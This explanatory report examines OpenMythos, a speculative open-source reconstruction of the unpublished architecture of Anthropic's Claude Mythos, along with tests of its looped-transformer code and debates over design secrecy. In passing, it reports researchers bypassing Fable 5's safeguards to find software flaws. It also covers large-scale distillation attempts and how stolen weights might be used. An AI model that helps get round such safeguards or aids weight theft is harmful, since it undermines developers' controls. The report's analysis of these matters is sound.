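# Rebuilding closed AI models from public descriptions, and whether secrecy about their design protects safety

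## What do AI companies keep secret, and what does it mean to rebuild a model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing how likely each possible next fragment is, given the text so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their most capable models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. They do not release these networks, and they publish little about how they built them. Some outsiders write code for what they think the hidden design is. Kye Gomez did this in April 2026 with *OpenMythos*, his attempt to reconstruct the unpublished design of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. How much people can learn from such a rebuild, and whether the secrecy protects anyone, both depend on which parts of a model the company has kept secret.

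People in the field classify models by what their makers release. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) calls a model *open weights* if anyone may download and run its trained network, and *open source* if its maker also releases the training data and code so that others can replicate or change it. He distinguishes both from models such as Claude and GPT, which customers can use only through an API, a connection that sends text to the company's servers and returns text. A *closed model* is one whose maker keeps the trained network private, so outsiders can use it only through the maker's service, or not at all. Some models fall between these categories. Nvidia, for example, publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models, but not all of it.

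### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a small example. A program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. It then looks up a list of numbers for each token. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the list has 768 numbers, and this length is the model's *hidden dimension*. The list is called the token's *hidden state*, and its numbers change as the computation goes on.

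The hidden states pass through a stack of *layers*, twelve in this case. In each layer, *attention* first brings information from earlier positions into the current one. It computes a score for each earlier token and adds in a mixture of their contents, weighted by the scores. After the phrase "the key to the cabinets", the next word should be "is", not "are", and attention can carry the information that "key" is singular to the end of the phrase. A *feed-forward network* then works on each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, puts each through a simple curve called an activation function, and compresses the result back to 768.

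After the last layer, the program compares the final hidden state with every entry in the vocabulary and gets 50,257 scores, called *logits*. If z_i is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over the whole vocabulary. The program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next one. Many recent models write a passage of working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Since each written token goes back in as input, the working allows more computation than a single pass through the layers. People can also read the working, whereas the hidden states are long rows of numbers.

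This computation depends on the model's architecture and its weights. The *architecture* is the set of operations, their order and their sizes. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has twelve layers and a width of 768, with attention before feed-forward in each layer. The *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers those operations use, about 124 million of them in the same model. They start out random, and training on an enormous amount of text adjusts them to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Later stages adjust them further, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The data, settings and stages make up the *training recipe*.

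### What a company can hold back

A company can keep a model's architecture secret, including the number of layers and whether it uses a *mixture of experts*, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. It can also withhold the weights. Anyone with the weights file and the necessary hardware can run the model without the company's filters, and the company cannot cut off their access. The training data and the rest of the recipe can also be kept secret, and are often harder to guess because the finished network contains no list of the texts and rewards used to train it.

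Companies can also keep the serving code secret. This software spreads the network over many chips and may add hidden instructions or screen incoming requests. An outsider who tests a model through an API tests this software along with the network. Lastly, a company can withhold access to the model from everyone or allow only customers it has vetted.

Companies may publish some parts of a model's design and keep others secret. OpenAI gave GPT-3's layer count and dimensions in its 2020 paper but kept the weights secret. Many companies that release a model's weights, and with them a usable description of its architecture, keep the training text secret.

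### What a file of weights gives away

It is hard to keep a model's architecture secret from someone who has its weights. Developers store the weights as *tensors*, which are arrays of numbers, in a file that commonly opens with a table of contents. Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models, prints an entry from GPT-2's file in its *Safetensors documentation*. The entry gives a tensor's name (h.10.ln_1.weight), number type (F32) and shape ([768]). It also gives the tensor's place in the file, where it takes up 3,072 bytes, or four bytes for each of its 768 numbers. Readers can infer similar details about the architecture from other entries in the file.

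| Tensor name | Shape | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| wte.weight | 50257 × 768 | a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a hidden dimension of 768 |
| wpe.weight | 1024 × 768 | room for 1,024 tokens of text at a time |
| h.10.ln_1.weight | 768 | an eleventh layer (the count starts at 0) with a step that rescales the hidden state |
| h.10.attn.c_attn.weight | 768 × 2304 | attention that computes three lists of 768 numbers for each token |
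| h.10.mlp.c_fc.weight | 768 × 3072 | a feed-forward network that expands the hidden state fourfold |

The full listing contains layers numbered from 0 to 11, and a reader can rebuild nearly the whole network from the names and shapes. It does not show how many attention heads, or parallel parts, each layer divides its attention into, because twelve heads of 64 numbers and six of 128 fill the same array. It also does not name the activation function or show whether the network runs the same layers several times before producing a token, since the file would list them only once either way.

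*How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* is an online forum discussion about whether such gaps would stop a thief. One participant expected that trying each standard activation function and running some benchmarks would not take very long. Another estimated that the work could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the design contained, and recalled that getting Google's Gemma to work properly took a decent effort even with a paper and a faulty implementation to start from. These are guesses, and the wide range of the second reflects how little anybody knows about unpublished designs. Another point in the discussion was that a thief who can reach the weights can very likely take some of the code too, which would make the architecture fairly easy to work out.

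The weights can't be worked out from the architecture. Someone who knows the complete architecture of GPT-2 can write a few hundred lines of code that create every tensor in the table at the right size, but can only fill them with random numbers. The resulting network gives each of the 50,257 tokens roughly the same probability and produces gibberish. The 124 million values have to come from training, and the same code trained on different data produces different models.

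### Reconstruction, reproduction, distillation, theft and leaks

Five activities are easy to confuse in reports about closed models, and they leave people with very different things in their hands.

A *reconstruction* is code that expresses a guess, based on public research, about a closed model's architecture. The code produces a network with the supposed architecture but no trained weights. The maker of *OpenMythos* describes it as a "theoretical reconstruction" based only on public research and speculation. Çelebi (2026), in *OpenMythos project attempts to reconstruct Claude Mythos design*, reported that it was neither a leaked model nor a distillation. A *reproduction* requires much more, because somebody must train a model until its measured performance matches the original's. That takes data, computing power and a recipe that works, and the resulting model can have a different architecture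 from the original.

In *distillation*, a developer sends a closed model many requests and trains another model on the replies. This can pass on the closed model's abilities without revealing how it works inside. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had identified large-scale attempts to distill Claude in order to train competing models in authoritarian countries.

*Weight theft* means copying the file of weights from the company's machines. The thief then has the model itself, with its abilities and most of its architecture. A *leak* makes withheld material public. Leaked weights would let anyone with enough hardware run the model, while a leaked design document would mainly help people who can train one.

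### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. In its *System Card* (2026), published with the announcement, the company said this was largely because the model was skilled at attacking software. In Anthropic's tests, the model had, without human help, found and exploited *zero-day* vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's maker, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, had not required the restriction. In a few paragraphs on how the model was made, the document describes training on a proprietary mix of internet text, public and private datasets and text from other models, followed by substantial further training to turn the network into an assistant. It does not give the model's architecture or size.

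Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. *Claude Project Glasswing*, the programme's page, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and the company gave access to more than 40 others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, announced about 150 more in over 15 countries. The company also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

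One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to all customers and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted ones, and described the two as the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests that concern hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those instead. Mythos 5 runs with some of these safeguards removed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that, less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

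On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced a shutdown for all customers because the company could not otherwise be sure of complying. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

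Anthropic has kept a public version and a version for vetted users through two updates. In September, it again offered Fable to everyone and Mythos only through its trusted access programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). From 9 November, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The price of a million input tokens has fallen from $25 for Mythos Preview to $8.

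Anthropic kept the design of its models secret even after it widened access to them. In April it had confined a model to some fifty organisations. In June it put a model on general sale, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the launch by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

A company can restrict access to a model without hiding its design, or hide the design without restricting access. Restricting access keeps attackers from using the model, while hiding the design can at most keep them from training a similar one. Even if they knew the design, they would still need the data, the computing power and the rest of the recipe. Companies also have commercial reasons to hide a design, so secrecy alone is not evidence that it improves safety. The questions that remain about a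 model like Mythos are what outsiders can establish by rebuilding it from public research and whether hiding its design makes anyone safer.

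## How does OpenMythos turn public research into a guess about Claude Mythos?

Kye Gomez, described by the programming website DEV Community as the founder of Swarms AI, published *OpenMythos* on the code-sharing site GitHub. Ecosyste.ms (2026), an index of public code, dates the project to 18 April, eleven days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. DEV Community dates it to 21 April. TechBriefly's *OpenMythos project claims Claude Mythos is a recurrent depth transformer* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released no technical paper on the model. Gomez therefore had to start from research on other models.

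Gomez proposes that Mythos is a *looped transformer*, also known as a recurrent-depth transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. His project consists of a program that builds such a network, along with a long introductory document, the README, where he gives his reasons. At the end of the README he lists eight papers, a blog post and seven posts on X. In the first post on the list, Sigrid Jin gives looped transformers as the reason Mythos is so good. In two others, Yuekun Yao and Hayden Prairie write about their own new papers on looped models. The list includes nothing from Anthropic. Gomez calls the project speculative and states in a disclaimer that it has no connection with the company.

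### One layer, run sixteen times

An ordinary transformer runs each layer once per token, whereas a looped one passes the hidden states through some layers more than once, using the same weights. The idea dates from the Universal Transformer of 2018. In a September 2026 article, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka illustrates the tradeoff with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weights model that runs its 22 layers twice. It stores weights for only 22 layers but needs about as much computation per token as a model with 44 separate layers.

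Gomez divides his network into opening layers, a looped block and closing layers. OpenMythos' *Class Reference*, the project's technical documentation, gives the steps and default sizes. The program first turns each token into a list of 2,048 numbers, called a hidden state. Two ordinary layers, the *prelude*, process the hidden states once, and the program saves a copy of the result, called e. A single layer then runs up to sixteen times, each time on the output of its previous run. Two more ordinary layers, the *coda*, run once, and the program computes the logits from the final hidden state. The network therefore stores five layers but can perform up to twenty layer runs, because the middle layer repeats.

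Each pass through the loop follows this rule:

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + Transformer(h(t), e)

h(t) is the hidden state after t passes, and A·h(t) is the part of it that carries over into the next pass. A is a diagonal matrix, so it multiplies each of the hidden state's 2,048 numbers by its own factor without mixing them. The term B·e adds back some of e, the saved output of the prelude, so the original text keeps its influence however many passes the program makes. Training sets the values of A and B. The last term is the output of the layer's attention and feed-forward network, which process the hidden state together with e on each pass.

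The model writes no tokens during these passes, so people cannot read any reasoning that happens in the loop.

### Why training can blow up

Because the program applies A again on every pass, small differences compound. This is easiest to see if we leave out the transformer term and follow just one of the 2,048 numbers, with a factor a and a constant input b·e. After T passes its value is

h(T) = a^T·h(0) + b·e·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1))

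If a is 0.9, only 19% of the starting value remains after sixteen passes, and the number settles near 10·b·e. If a is exactly 1, every pass adds another b·e and the number keeps growing. If a is 1.1, the starting value grows 4.6-fold after sixteen passes and about 446-fold after 64, the number of passes in the largest OpenMythos configuration. Training fails when hidden states grow like this.

For any matrix A, the effect of the starting value dies out if the *spectral radius*, written ρ(A), is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest factor, ignoring signs, by which the matrix stretches any of its eigenvectors, the vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged. In a diagonal matrix, it is the largest entry, again ignoring signs.

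Gomez takes his method for keeping it below 1 from Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, who analysed looping with the mathematics that engineers use for control systems. A quantity that decays at a constant rate, like the charge on a capacitor, keeps the same fraction of its value over each equal stretch of time. If the rate is r and the time step is Δ, that fraction is exp(−Δ·r), which lies between 0 and 1 whenever r and Δ are positive. Training can therefore adjust the rate and the time step freely, provided that neither can become negative. The blog post *Architecture Verified Mythology Intact*, whose author ran the OpenMythos code, gives the formula in the program:

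A = exp(−exp(log_dt + log_A))

Training can move log_dt and log_A up or down, but the result always stays between 0 and 1, because the inner exponential turns their sum into a positive number, the minus sign makes it negative, and the outer exponential is then taken of a negative number. Both values start at 0, which gives exp(−1), or about 0.368. A sum of −2 gives 0.87, and a sum of 2 gives 0.0006.

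This guarantee covers only the first two terms of the update rule, because Prairie and colleagues dropped the transformer term to get a system simple enough to analyse. Even with A under control, they saw the training error jump late in long runs, after about 170,000 steps, which they dealt with by rescaling e to a standard size. According to its documentation, OpenMythos rescales the sum of h and e before the transformer layer but adds B·e without rescaling e first. The documentation describes the looped model as "unconditionally stable", which goes further than the paper's analysis.

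### What the Parcae team measured

Designers of earlier looped models either fixed A so that ρ(A) was exactly 1 or let training choose A freely. Prairie and colleagues found that the training runs that failed had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, while successful runs stayed below 1. They also tried five learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. Parcae trained successfully at all five, while a basic version of an earlier looped design did so only at the lowest rate, and a version with extra rescaling of the hidden state did so only at the two lowest.

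The team then compared Parcae with ordinary transformers. Gomez writes in the README that a looped model with 770 million parameters matches an ordinary one with 1.3 billion. That is nearly true on one of the paper's measures. In the table, Core and Core-Extended are collections of benchmark tasks, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

| Model | Core (higher is better) | Core-Extended (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
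|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 770 million | 22.42 | 14.20 | 13.08 |
| Parcae, 770 million, 8 passes | 25.07 | 15.19 | 12.49 |
| Ordinary, 1.3 billion | 25.45 | 15.90 | 11.95 |

Looping closed 87.5% of the gap between the two ordinary models on Core, but only 58% on Core-Extended and 52% on perplexity.

The looped model also used more computation. The team trained models of the same size on the same text, but Parcae ran the middle third of its layers eight times, so each token went through about 3.3 times as many layer runs as in an ordinary model with the same number of layers. A separate experiment with 140-million-parameter models held computation equal. There, the looped model scored slightly lower on Core at the smallest compute budget (7.6 against 7.9) and higher at the largest (16.2 against 15.0).

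Running a finished model for more passes reduced its prediction error, but the improvement levelled off near the number of passes used in training. The error followed the curve L(T) = L∞ + Z·exp(−z·T), where T is the number of passes and L∞ is the error that remains however many passes are run. Prairie and colleagues tested models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and left larger models and much deeper loops as open questions. The largest OpenMythos configuration has a trillion parameters and 64 passes, so their measurements provide little evidence of how well it would work.

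### The other borrowed parts

A loop gives a network depth without many weights. Gomez reasons that a model that can handle code, mathematics, literature and law also needs breadth, so he replaces the feed-forward network in the looped layer with a mixture of experts. He follows DeepSeekMoE, a 2024 design from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By default the layer contains 64 small expert networks. A router scores them for each token and selects four, and two shared experts run for every token. A correction to the scores keeps the router from overusing a few experts. Because the hidden state changes with each pass through the loop, the router can choose different experts each time.

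He also takes the compressed attention memory from DeepSeek. Attention needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token, and programs save these lists to avoid recomputing them. For long texts, the saved lists take up a lot of memory. OpenMythos can use either *grouped-query attention*, in which several attention heads share keys and values, or *multi-latent attention*, which comes from the DeepSeek-V2 model. With multi-latent attention, the program saves a compressed version of the keys and values and expands it when needed.

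According to the documentation, multi-latent attention needs 10 to 20 times less memory than standard attention in large models, but the formula printed there gives a smaller reduction. With the default sixteen heads, multi-latent attention stores 1,536 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 4,096 for standard attention and 1,024 for the grouped method. Adding more heads of the same size never raises the reduction above a factor of four. Looping also increases memory use because each pass produces its own keys and values, as Raschka explains, and OpenMythos stores them separately. Gomez's claim that memory does not grow with the depth of reasoning is true of the weights but not of the stored keys and values.

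If every pass uses identical weights, the same layer has to do both the early and the late work on a problem. Gomez lets the passes differ in two ways. The program marks the hidden state with the number of the current pass, an idea he credits to a post on X by a researcher known as davidad. It also has a small adapter, based on the 2024 paper *Relaxed Recursive Transformers* by Sangmin Bae and colleagues. The adapter reduces the layer's output from 2,048 numbers to 16, multiplies those by 16 factors specific to the current pass, expands the result back to 2,048 numbers and adds it to the output. With sixteen passes, only 256 of the adapter's numbers are specific to a pass.

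The last part is learned halting, which lets the program stop early on easy tokens. Graves proposed the method in 2016, and the Universal Transformer used it two years later. After each pass, a small learned function gives every position in the text a probability of stopping. The program adds up each position's probabilities over successive passes and stops that position when the total exceeds 0.99. Suppose the function gives a position 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 on the first three passes. The position stops after the third, and its output is 0.3·h(1) + 0.5·h(2) + 0.2·h(3), with the last weight reduced from 0.4 to 0.2 so that the weights sum to 1.

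Gomez supplies seven ready-made configurations, named after their approximate number of parameters. These are the smallest and the largest:

| | mythos_1b | mythos_1t |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension | 2,048 | 16,384 |
| Experts | 64 | 512 |
| Width of each expert | 2,048 | 34,560 |
| Maximum passes | 16 | 64 |
| Longest text it can take in (tokens) | about 4,000 | 1 million |
| Longest output (tokens) | about 4,000 | 128,000 |

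The smallest has exactly 1,064,028,034 parameters, of which the 64 experts account for about 805 million. None of these figures comes from Mythos itself.

### From behaviour to design

Gomez's case for the loop starts from how Mythos behaves. He writes in the README that the model feels different from others on novel questions, that it handles long chains of steps without writing them out, and that its recall of facts can be inconsistent. He points to research in which looped models showed similar strengths and weaknesses. He gives no test results for Mythos on any of these points, and few outsiders had access to the model at the time to check them.

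The evidence on novel questions comes from *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), which trained small networks on invented facts about 2,000 entities. Some questions required combining two facts. For example, to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. The networks saw every fact individually in training, but 5% of the facts never appeared in the two-step training questions. A four-layer network that ran its layers at least twice learned to combine these facts anyway. The same network without a loop never did, and neither did an eight-layer network that used as much computation as two passes.

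The looped networks acquired this ability abruptly, after thousands of rounds of training on the same data. Gomez uses this sudden jump to explain why Mythos feels different on novel questions. But the jump happened during training, and someone using a finished model cannot tell whether it gained its abilities suddenly or gradually.

Kohli and colleagues also studied longer chains. Networks trained on chains of up to twelve facts could answer questions with as many as nineteen when given more passes, but too many passes made their answers worse, a problem known as *overthinking*. These networks had no prelude or coda, no learned halting and no repeated input. Gomez writes that adding e on every pass keeps the hidden state from drifting, but Kohli and colleagues found that feeding the input back in did not fix overthinking on their tasks.

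Gomez claims that a pass through the loop can replace a step of written reasoning, relying on a proof in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a looped transformer that reproduces a chain of thought with as many passes as the chain has steps. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this network also needs an extra token position for every step, a longer hidden state and more attention heads. Gomez writes that a looped model "implicitly simulates" the steps, which implies that it will learn to work this way, but the proof establishes only that such a network is possible.

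His point about uneven recall also goes back to Saunshi and colleagues. They trained one network that ran twelve layers twice and another with 24 separate layers, both on 250 billion tokens. The looped network averaged 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for the other, but had worse perplexity (7.90 against 7.40). Across their experiments, looping helped reasoning more than memory. Gomez sees the same pattern in Mythos, but his own design makes this a weak clue. The looped network had half as many layers in which to store facts, whereas OpenMythos has a great deal of storage because its loop contains up to 512 experts.

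These observations support the looped design only if a model without a loop would be less likely to produce them. Ordinary transformers also get facts wrong, and better data or more reinforcement learning can also improve a model's performance on new problems and long chains of steps. Raschka thought the rumour that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses some form of looping was highly likely to be true, but he still attributed the model's quality mainly to its training recipe and data. Gomez does not compare his explanation with such alternatives.

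### Where the wording outruns the disclaimer

Gomez qualifies most of the README's claims about Mythos with "suspected" or "likely", which fits his disclaimer. But he writes that Mythos "almost certainly has some version of" learned halting, because it cannot run the maximum number of passes on every input. Learned halting stops a loop early, so its presence cannot be more certain than that of the loop, which he only suspects. Looped models can also work without learned halting. Nanbeige4.2-3B always makes two passes, and Raschka found that the published code for Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, computes all four passes before it selects an output.

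Gomez also calls Parcae the "most likely class of solution" that Anthropic used to make Mythos trainable. Prairie and colleagues published the Parcae paper in April 2026, after Anthropic had trained Mythos, so the company would have had to develop something similar independently. It could also have used a different method, such as rescaling the hidden state, which earlier researchers had used to train looped models.

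### Trained versions

Gomez released no trained weights with the code, but he included a script for training the three-billion-parameter configuration on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages, with a target of 30 billion tokens.

A few trained models have appeared since. A Hugging Face user trained *OpenMythos Tiny (FineWeb-Edu)*, which follows the OpenMythos design and has 17.1 million parameters, about a seventh of the size of the smallest GPT-2. SAXON-AI made *Byte Mythos* by modifying Gomez's code and copying in some of the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an existing open-weights model. The developers gave the result minimal training and describe it as "occasionally incoherent". LH-Tech-AI published a much larger model that is also called OpenMythos, but it is based on Qwen3.6-27B, not Gomez's design. None of these models contains weights from Claude Mythos.

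## What can running a reconstruction test, and what can it not?

OpenMythos is a program that anyone can run, and several people did within days of its release. Running it can test whether the code does what Gomez writes in the README and, with enough computing power, whether a network of this design learns well when trained. It can't test whether Claude Mythos has this design, because nothing from Mythos goes into the program. Evidence for that has to come from Mythos itself, and the argument that circulated on X in April 2026 relied on Mythos's benchmark scores.

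### Tests on the untrained code

A.C. Jokela's *Architecture Verified Mythology Intact* describes running the one-billion-parameter configuration on a home computer. Jokela first tested the carry-over matrix A. Its spectral radius before training should be about 0.3679, and Jokela measured 0.367879.

Rounding can break the guarantee that this number, A, stays below 1. The program lets the sum of log_dt and log_A fall as low as −20, where A is only about two billionths below 1 and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. *Remediation*, a set of proposed repairs by the GitHub user supernavyl, raises the limit to −10, which keeps A at or below about 0.99995. The flaw probably matters little in practice, since A stayed far below 1 in the reported training runs that used Gomez's formula.

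Jokela then ran the same 128 tokens through the untrained network several times, varying the number of passes. After one pass, the network's most likely next token matched the sixteen-pass result at 35% of positions. Agreement rose to 81% after four passes and 96% after twelve. The loop therefore changes the output, but by less with each pass. An untrained network has no right answer to approach, so the test can't show that more passes improve the output.

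For another experiment, Jokela switched off learned halting, forced A to fixed values and recorded the size of the hidden state after each pass. It was about 91 after the first pass in every case. If every pass keeps a fraction ρ of the old state and adds the same input of size 91, the size after n passes is a geometric series:

size(n) = 91·(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(n−1)) = 91·(1 − ρ^n)/(1 − ρ)

When ρ is exactly 1, the sum is 91·n. The table compares this formula with the measurements after eight passes.

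| ρ | Measured size | Size from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 144 | 144 |
| 0.9 | 517 | 518 |
| 1.0 | 726 | 728 |
| 1.2 | 1,498 | 1,501 |
| 1.5 | 4,476 | 4,482 |
| 2.0 | 23,232 | 23,205 |

The formula ignores how attention and the feed-forward network respond to the hidden state, yet it comes within 0.3% of every measurement, so the transformer layer must have added almost the same amount on each pass. The series also explains why the state grew by slightly more than a factor of two per pass at ρ = 2, which Jokela attributed to noise from the transformer layer. It predicts a factor of 255/127, or 2.008, for the last step, which matches the measured factor. The experiment mainly confirms the linear part of the update rule, A·h + B·e. It provides little evidence about a trained layer that reacts strongly to the hidden state, a case the Parcae analysis also left out.

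One test contradicted the documentation. Gomez writes in *OpenMythos* that a network trained on N passes can run on N + k passes and often does better on hard problems as a result. When Jokela asked for 24 passes, the program crashed at the seventeenth because the small adapter that lets the passes differ uses a table with one row per pass, and there were only sixteen rows. In *OpenMythos Teardown*, Clint shows a version of the code that avoids the crash by reusing the last row for later passes. Testing whether the extra passes help would require a trained network.

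Learned halting also saved no time. One pass took 141 milliseconds and sixteen took 2,071, so running time rose almost in proportion to the number of passes. The program leaves the loop early only when every position has stopped, which is very unlikely with 128 positions. And the network was untrained, so it had not learned which tokens were easy.

### Training the design

Jokela also tested whether training fails without Gomez's formula for A by training three small networks for 300 steps on random tokens, at a deliberately high learning rate. One network used the formula. The other two let training change A freely, one starting from 0.368 and the other from 0.95. Both of these unconstrained networks stopped learning within 20 steps, and Jokela concluded that this was the failure the Parcae paper warns about.

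The results don't support that conclusion for both networks. In the one that started at 0.95, the largest entry of A rose to 1.34. In the one that started at 0.368, it never exceeded 0.75 at any recorded step, yet that network stopped learning too. A spectral radius below 1 should have kept it stable, so something else must have gone wrong, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of the spectral radius. Both networks probably were stuck, since their gradients, which determine how the weights are adjusted, fell to zero, but the random data also contained nothing useful to learn. Both ended up giving all 512 tokens in their vocabulary the same probability, which is the best possible prediction for uniformly random tokens.

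Anyone who wants to train OpenMythos properly has to repair it first. *The Sheepwave Has a New Shape*, an essay about the excitement around the project, reports a review of its source code. The reviewer judged the stability formula to be one of the strongest parts but found gaps in the training script:

- **Halting:** The script has no penalty for using many passes. Graves included one in his original method because a network otherwise has little reason to stop early.
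- **Expert balancing:** The correction that should keep the router from overusing a few experts starts at zero, and the script never updates it. supernavyl independently found the same fault and called the balancing "silently inert". Since the experts hold most of the parameters, a router that neglects many of them wastes much of the network.
- **Efficiency:** Nothing in the project reproduces the efficiency figure that Gomez quotes from the Parcae paper.

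supernavyl also found that the script joins unrelated web pages without marking where one ends, so the network learns false connections between them. If someone trains OpenMythos as published and gets a poor model, these faults make it hard to tell whether the design or the script is to blame.

Another GitHub user, tonyzdev, ran the most thorough test of the trained design in *Add ablation flags … to enable depth-extrapolation training*, training thirteen versions with 117.8 million parameters each on about 491 million tokens of web text. A version trained with exactly eight passes had a perplexity (lower is better) of 57.9 when it ran eight passes and 170.7 with sixteen. For other versions, tonyzdev varied the number of passes between 4 and 16 at each training step. The table shows two of them. The standard version outputs a weighted mixture of the hidden states from all passes, as learned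 halting requires, while the modified one outputs only the last state.

| Passes when tested | Perplexity, standard output | Perplexity, last state only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,217 | 131.3 |
| 2 | 401.3 | 77.7 |
| 4 | 65.3 | 62.8 |
| 8 | 65.2 | 59.7 |
| 12 | 65.2 | 59.5 |
| 16 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| 64 | not reported | 61.7 |

With Gomez's halting method, passes beyond the fourth made no difference. Only the modified version improved steadily, up to twelve passes, and it did only slightly worse at 64. Its best score was no better than the 57.9 of the version trained with a fixed eight passes, so the change made the network more flexible but not more accurate. An automated code review on the same page found that the modified program can still leave the loop early, so some of the long runs may have made fewer passes than tonyzdev requested.

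A smaller experiment found the same limit on a task with clear right answers. PEPPERCORN, in *Does Giving an AI More "Thinking Time" Really Make It Smarter?*, trained a 3.4-million-parameter version to add two- to five-digit numbers using four passes. It solved every five-digit test problem with four passes, 86% with eight, 56% with 16 and 26% with 32. The hidden state hardly changed direction after the fourth pass, so the errors came either from small changes adding up or from running the network for more passes than it was trained with.

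PEPPERCORN repeated the training four times with different random starting weights. Two of the networks had largely mastered five-digit addition after 4,000 steps, but another took about 10,000 and the last about 16,000. Someone who trained only the slowest one and stopped early would have wrongly concluded that the design can't learn the task.

Larger looped models can fail in the same way. According to *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts*, a collection of test data, ByteDance's Ouro-1.4B scores highest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when it runs the four passes used in training. By twenty passes its score is close to zero, and it repeats itself without finishing its answers. Users can therefore expect extra passes to help with harder problems only if the developers have trained the model to use them.

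Other research estimates a smaller benefit from looping. The online primer *Recursive Transformers* describes 116 training runs in which Schwethelm and colleagues (2026) compared looped and ordinary networks that perform the same number of layer runs. They estimated that running a block of layers r times is worth about r^0.46 separate blocks, so four passes are worth about 1.9 blocks but use as much computation as four. A looped network with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with about 580 million but needed as much training computation as one with a billion. The primer also cites Gao and colleagues (2026), who report that looped mixture-of-experts networks can beat ordinary transformers given equal computation. That is more encouraging for Gomez, who also combines a loop with a mixture of experts, but Gao and colleagues tested a different design.

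### The GraphWalks argument

Even if OpenMythos trained perfectly, Anthropic could have built Mythos differently. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos vs Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4* (2026) relays an argument that Mythos does use looping. The argument comes from a post by the X account God of Prompt, which cited an analysis by Chris Hayduk and ByteDance's paper on Ouro. According to the post, the ByteDance researchers predicted that looping would help most with searching graphs, and Mythos has an enormous lead on GraphWalks, a graph-search test.

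In GraphWalks, the model reads a very long description of a network of nodes and has to list all the nodes a given number of steps from a starting node. It has to work in order, because it can't find the nodes three steps away until it knows which are two steps away. A looped transformer could in principle take one step per pass without writing anything down. In the system card, Anthropic confirms the scores of 80.0% for Mythos Preview, 38.7% for its earlier model Opus 4.6 and 21.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

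But a model without a loop could have produced this lead. Anthropic tested Mythos with its written reasoning set to maximum effort, so the model could have done the search step by step in text. The problems were also between 256,000 and a million tokens long, and half exceeded the public API's limit, so better training on long texts would raise the score whatever the architecture.

A related task could help separate these explanations. It uses texts of the same length but asks only which nodes point directly to a given node, so it doesn't require a chain of steps. Mythos scored 97.7%, but Anthropic reports no score for Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 alongside that result. If Opus 4.6 also did well, its weakness would lie in multi-step search, while a low score would suggest trouble with long texts.

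Another problem with the comparison is that GPT-5.4 may have been tested somewhat differently. Anthropic corrected the scoring method and changed the instructions to ask for nodes at exactly the given distance instead of up to that distance, but it took competitors' results from their developers' own documents or from public leaderboards.

God of Prompt also points to the USA Mathematical Olympiad, where Mythos scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.4, which scored 95.2%. If a high score were a sign of looping, GPT-5.4 would probably have a loop too, but it did worst of the three on GraphWalks.

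The argument's last point is that Mythos uses fewer tokens, as expected if it did some of its reasoning inside a loop. The evidence comes from BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information on the web. According to the post, Mythos reached 86.9% with 3 million tokens, while Opus 4.6 needed more than 10 million to reach 74%. Anthropic reports a best score of 83.7% for Opus 4.6, with an average of 1.11 million tokens per task, compared with 226,000 for Mythos.

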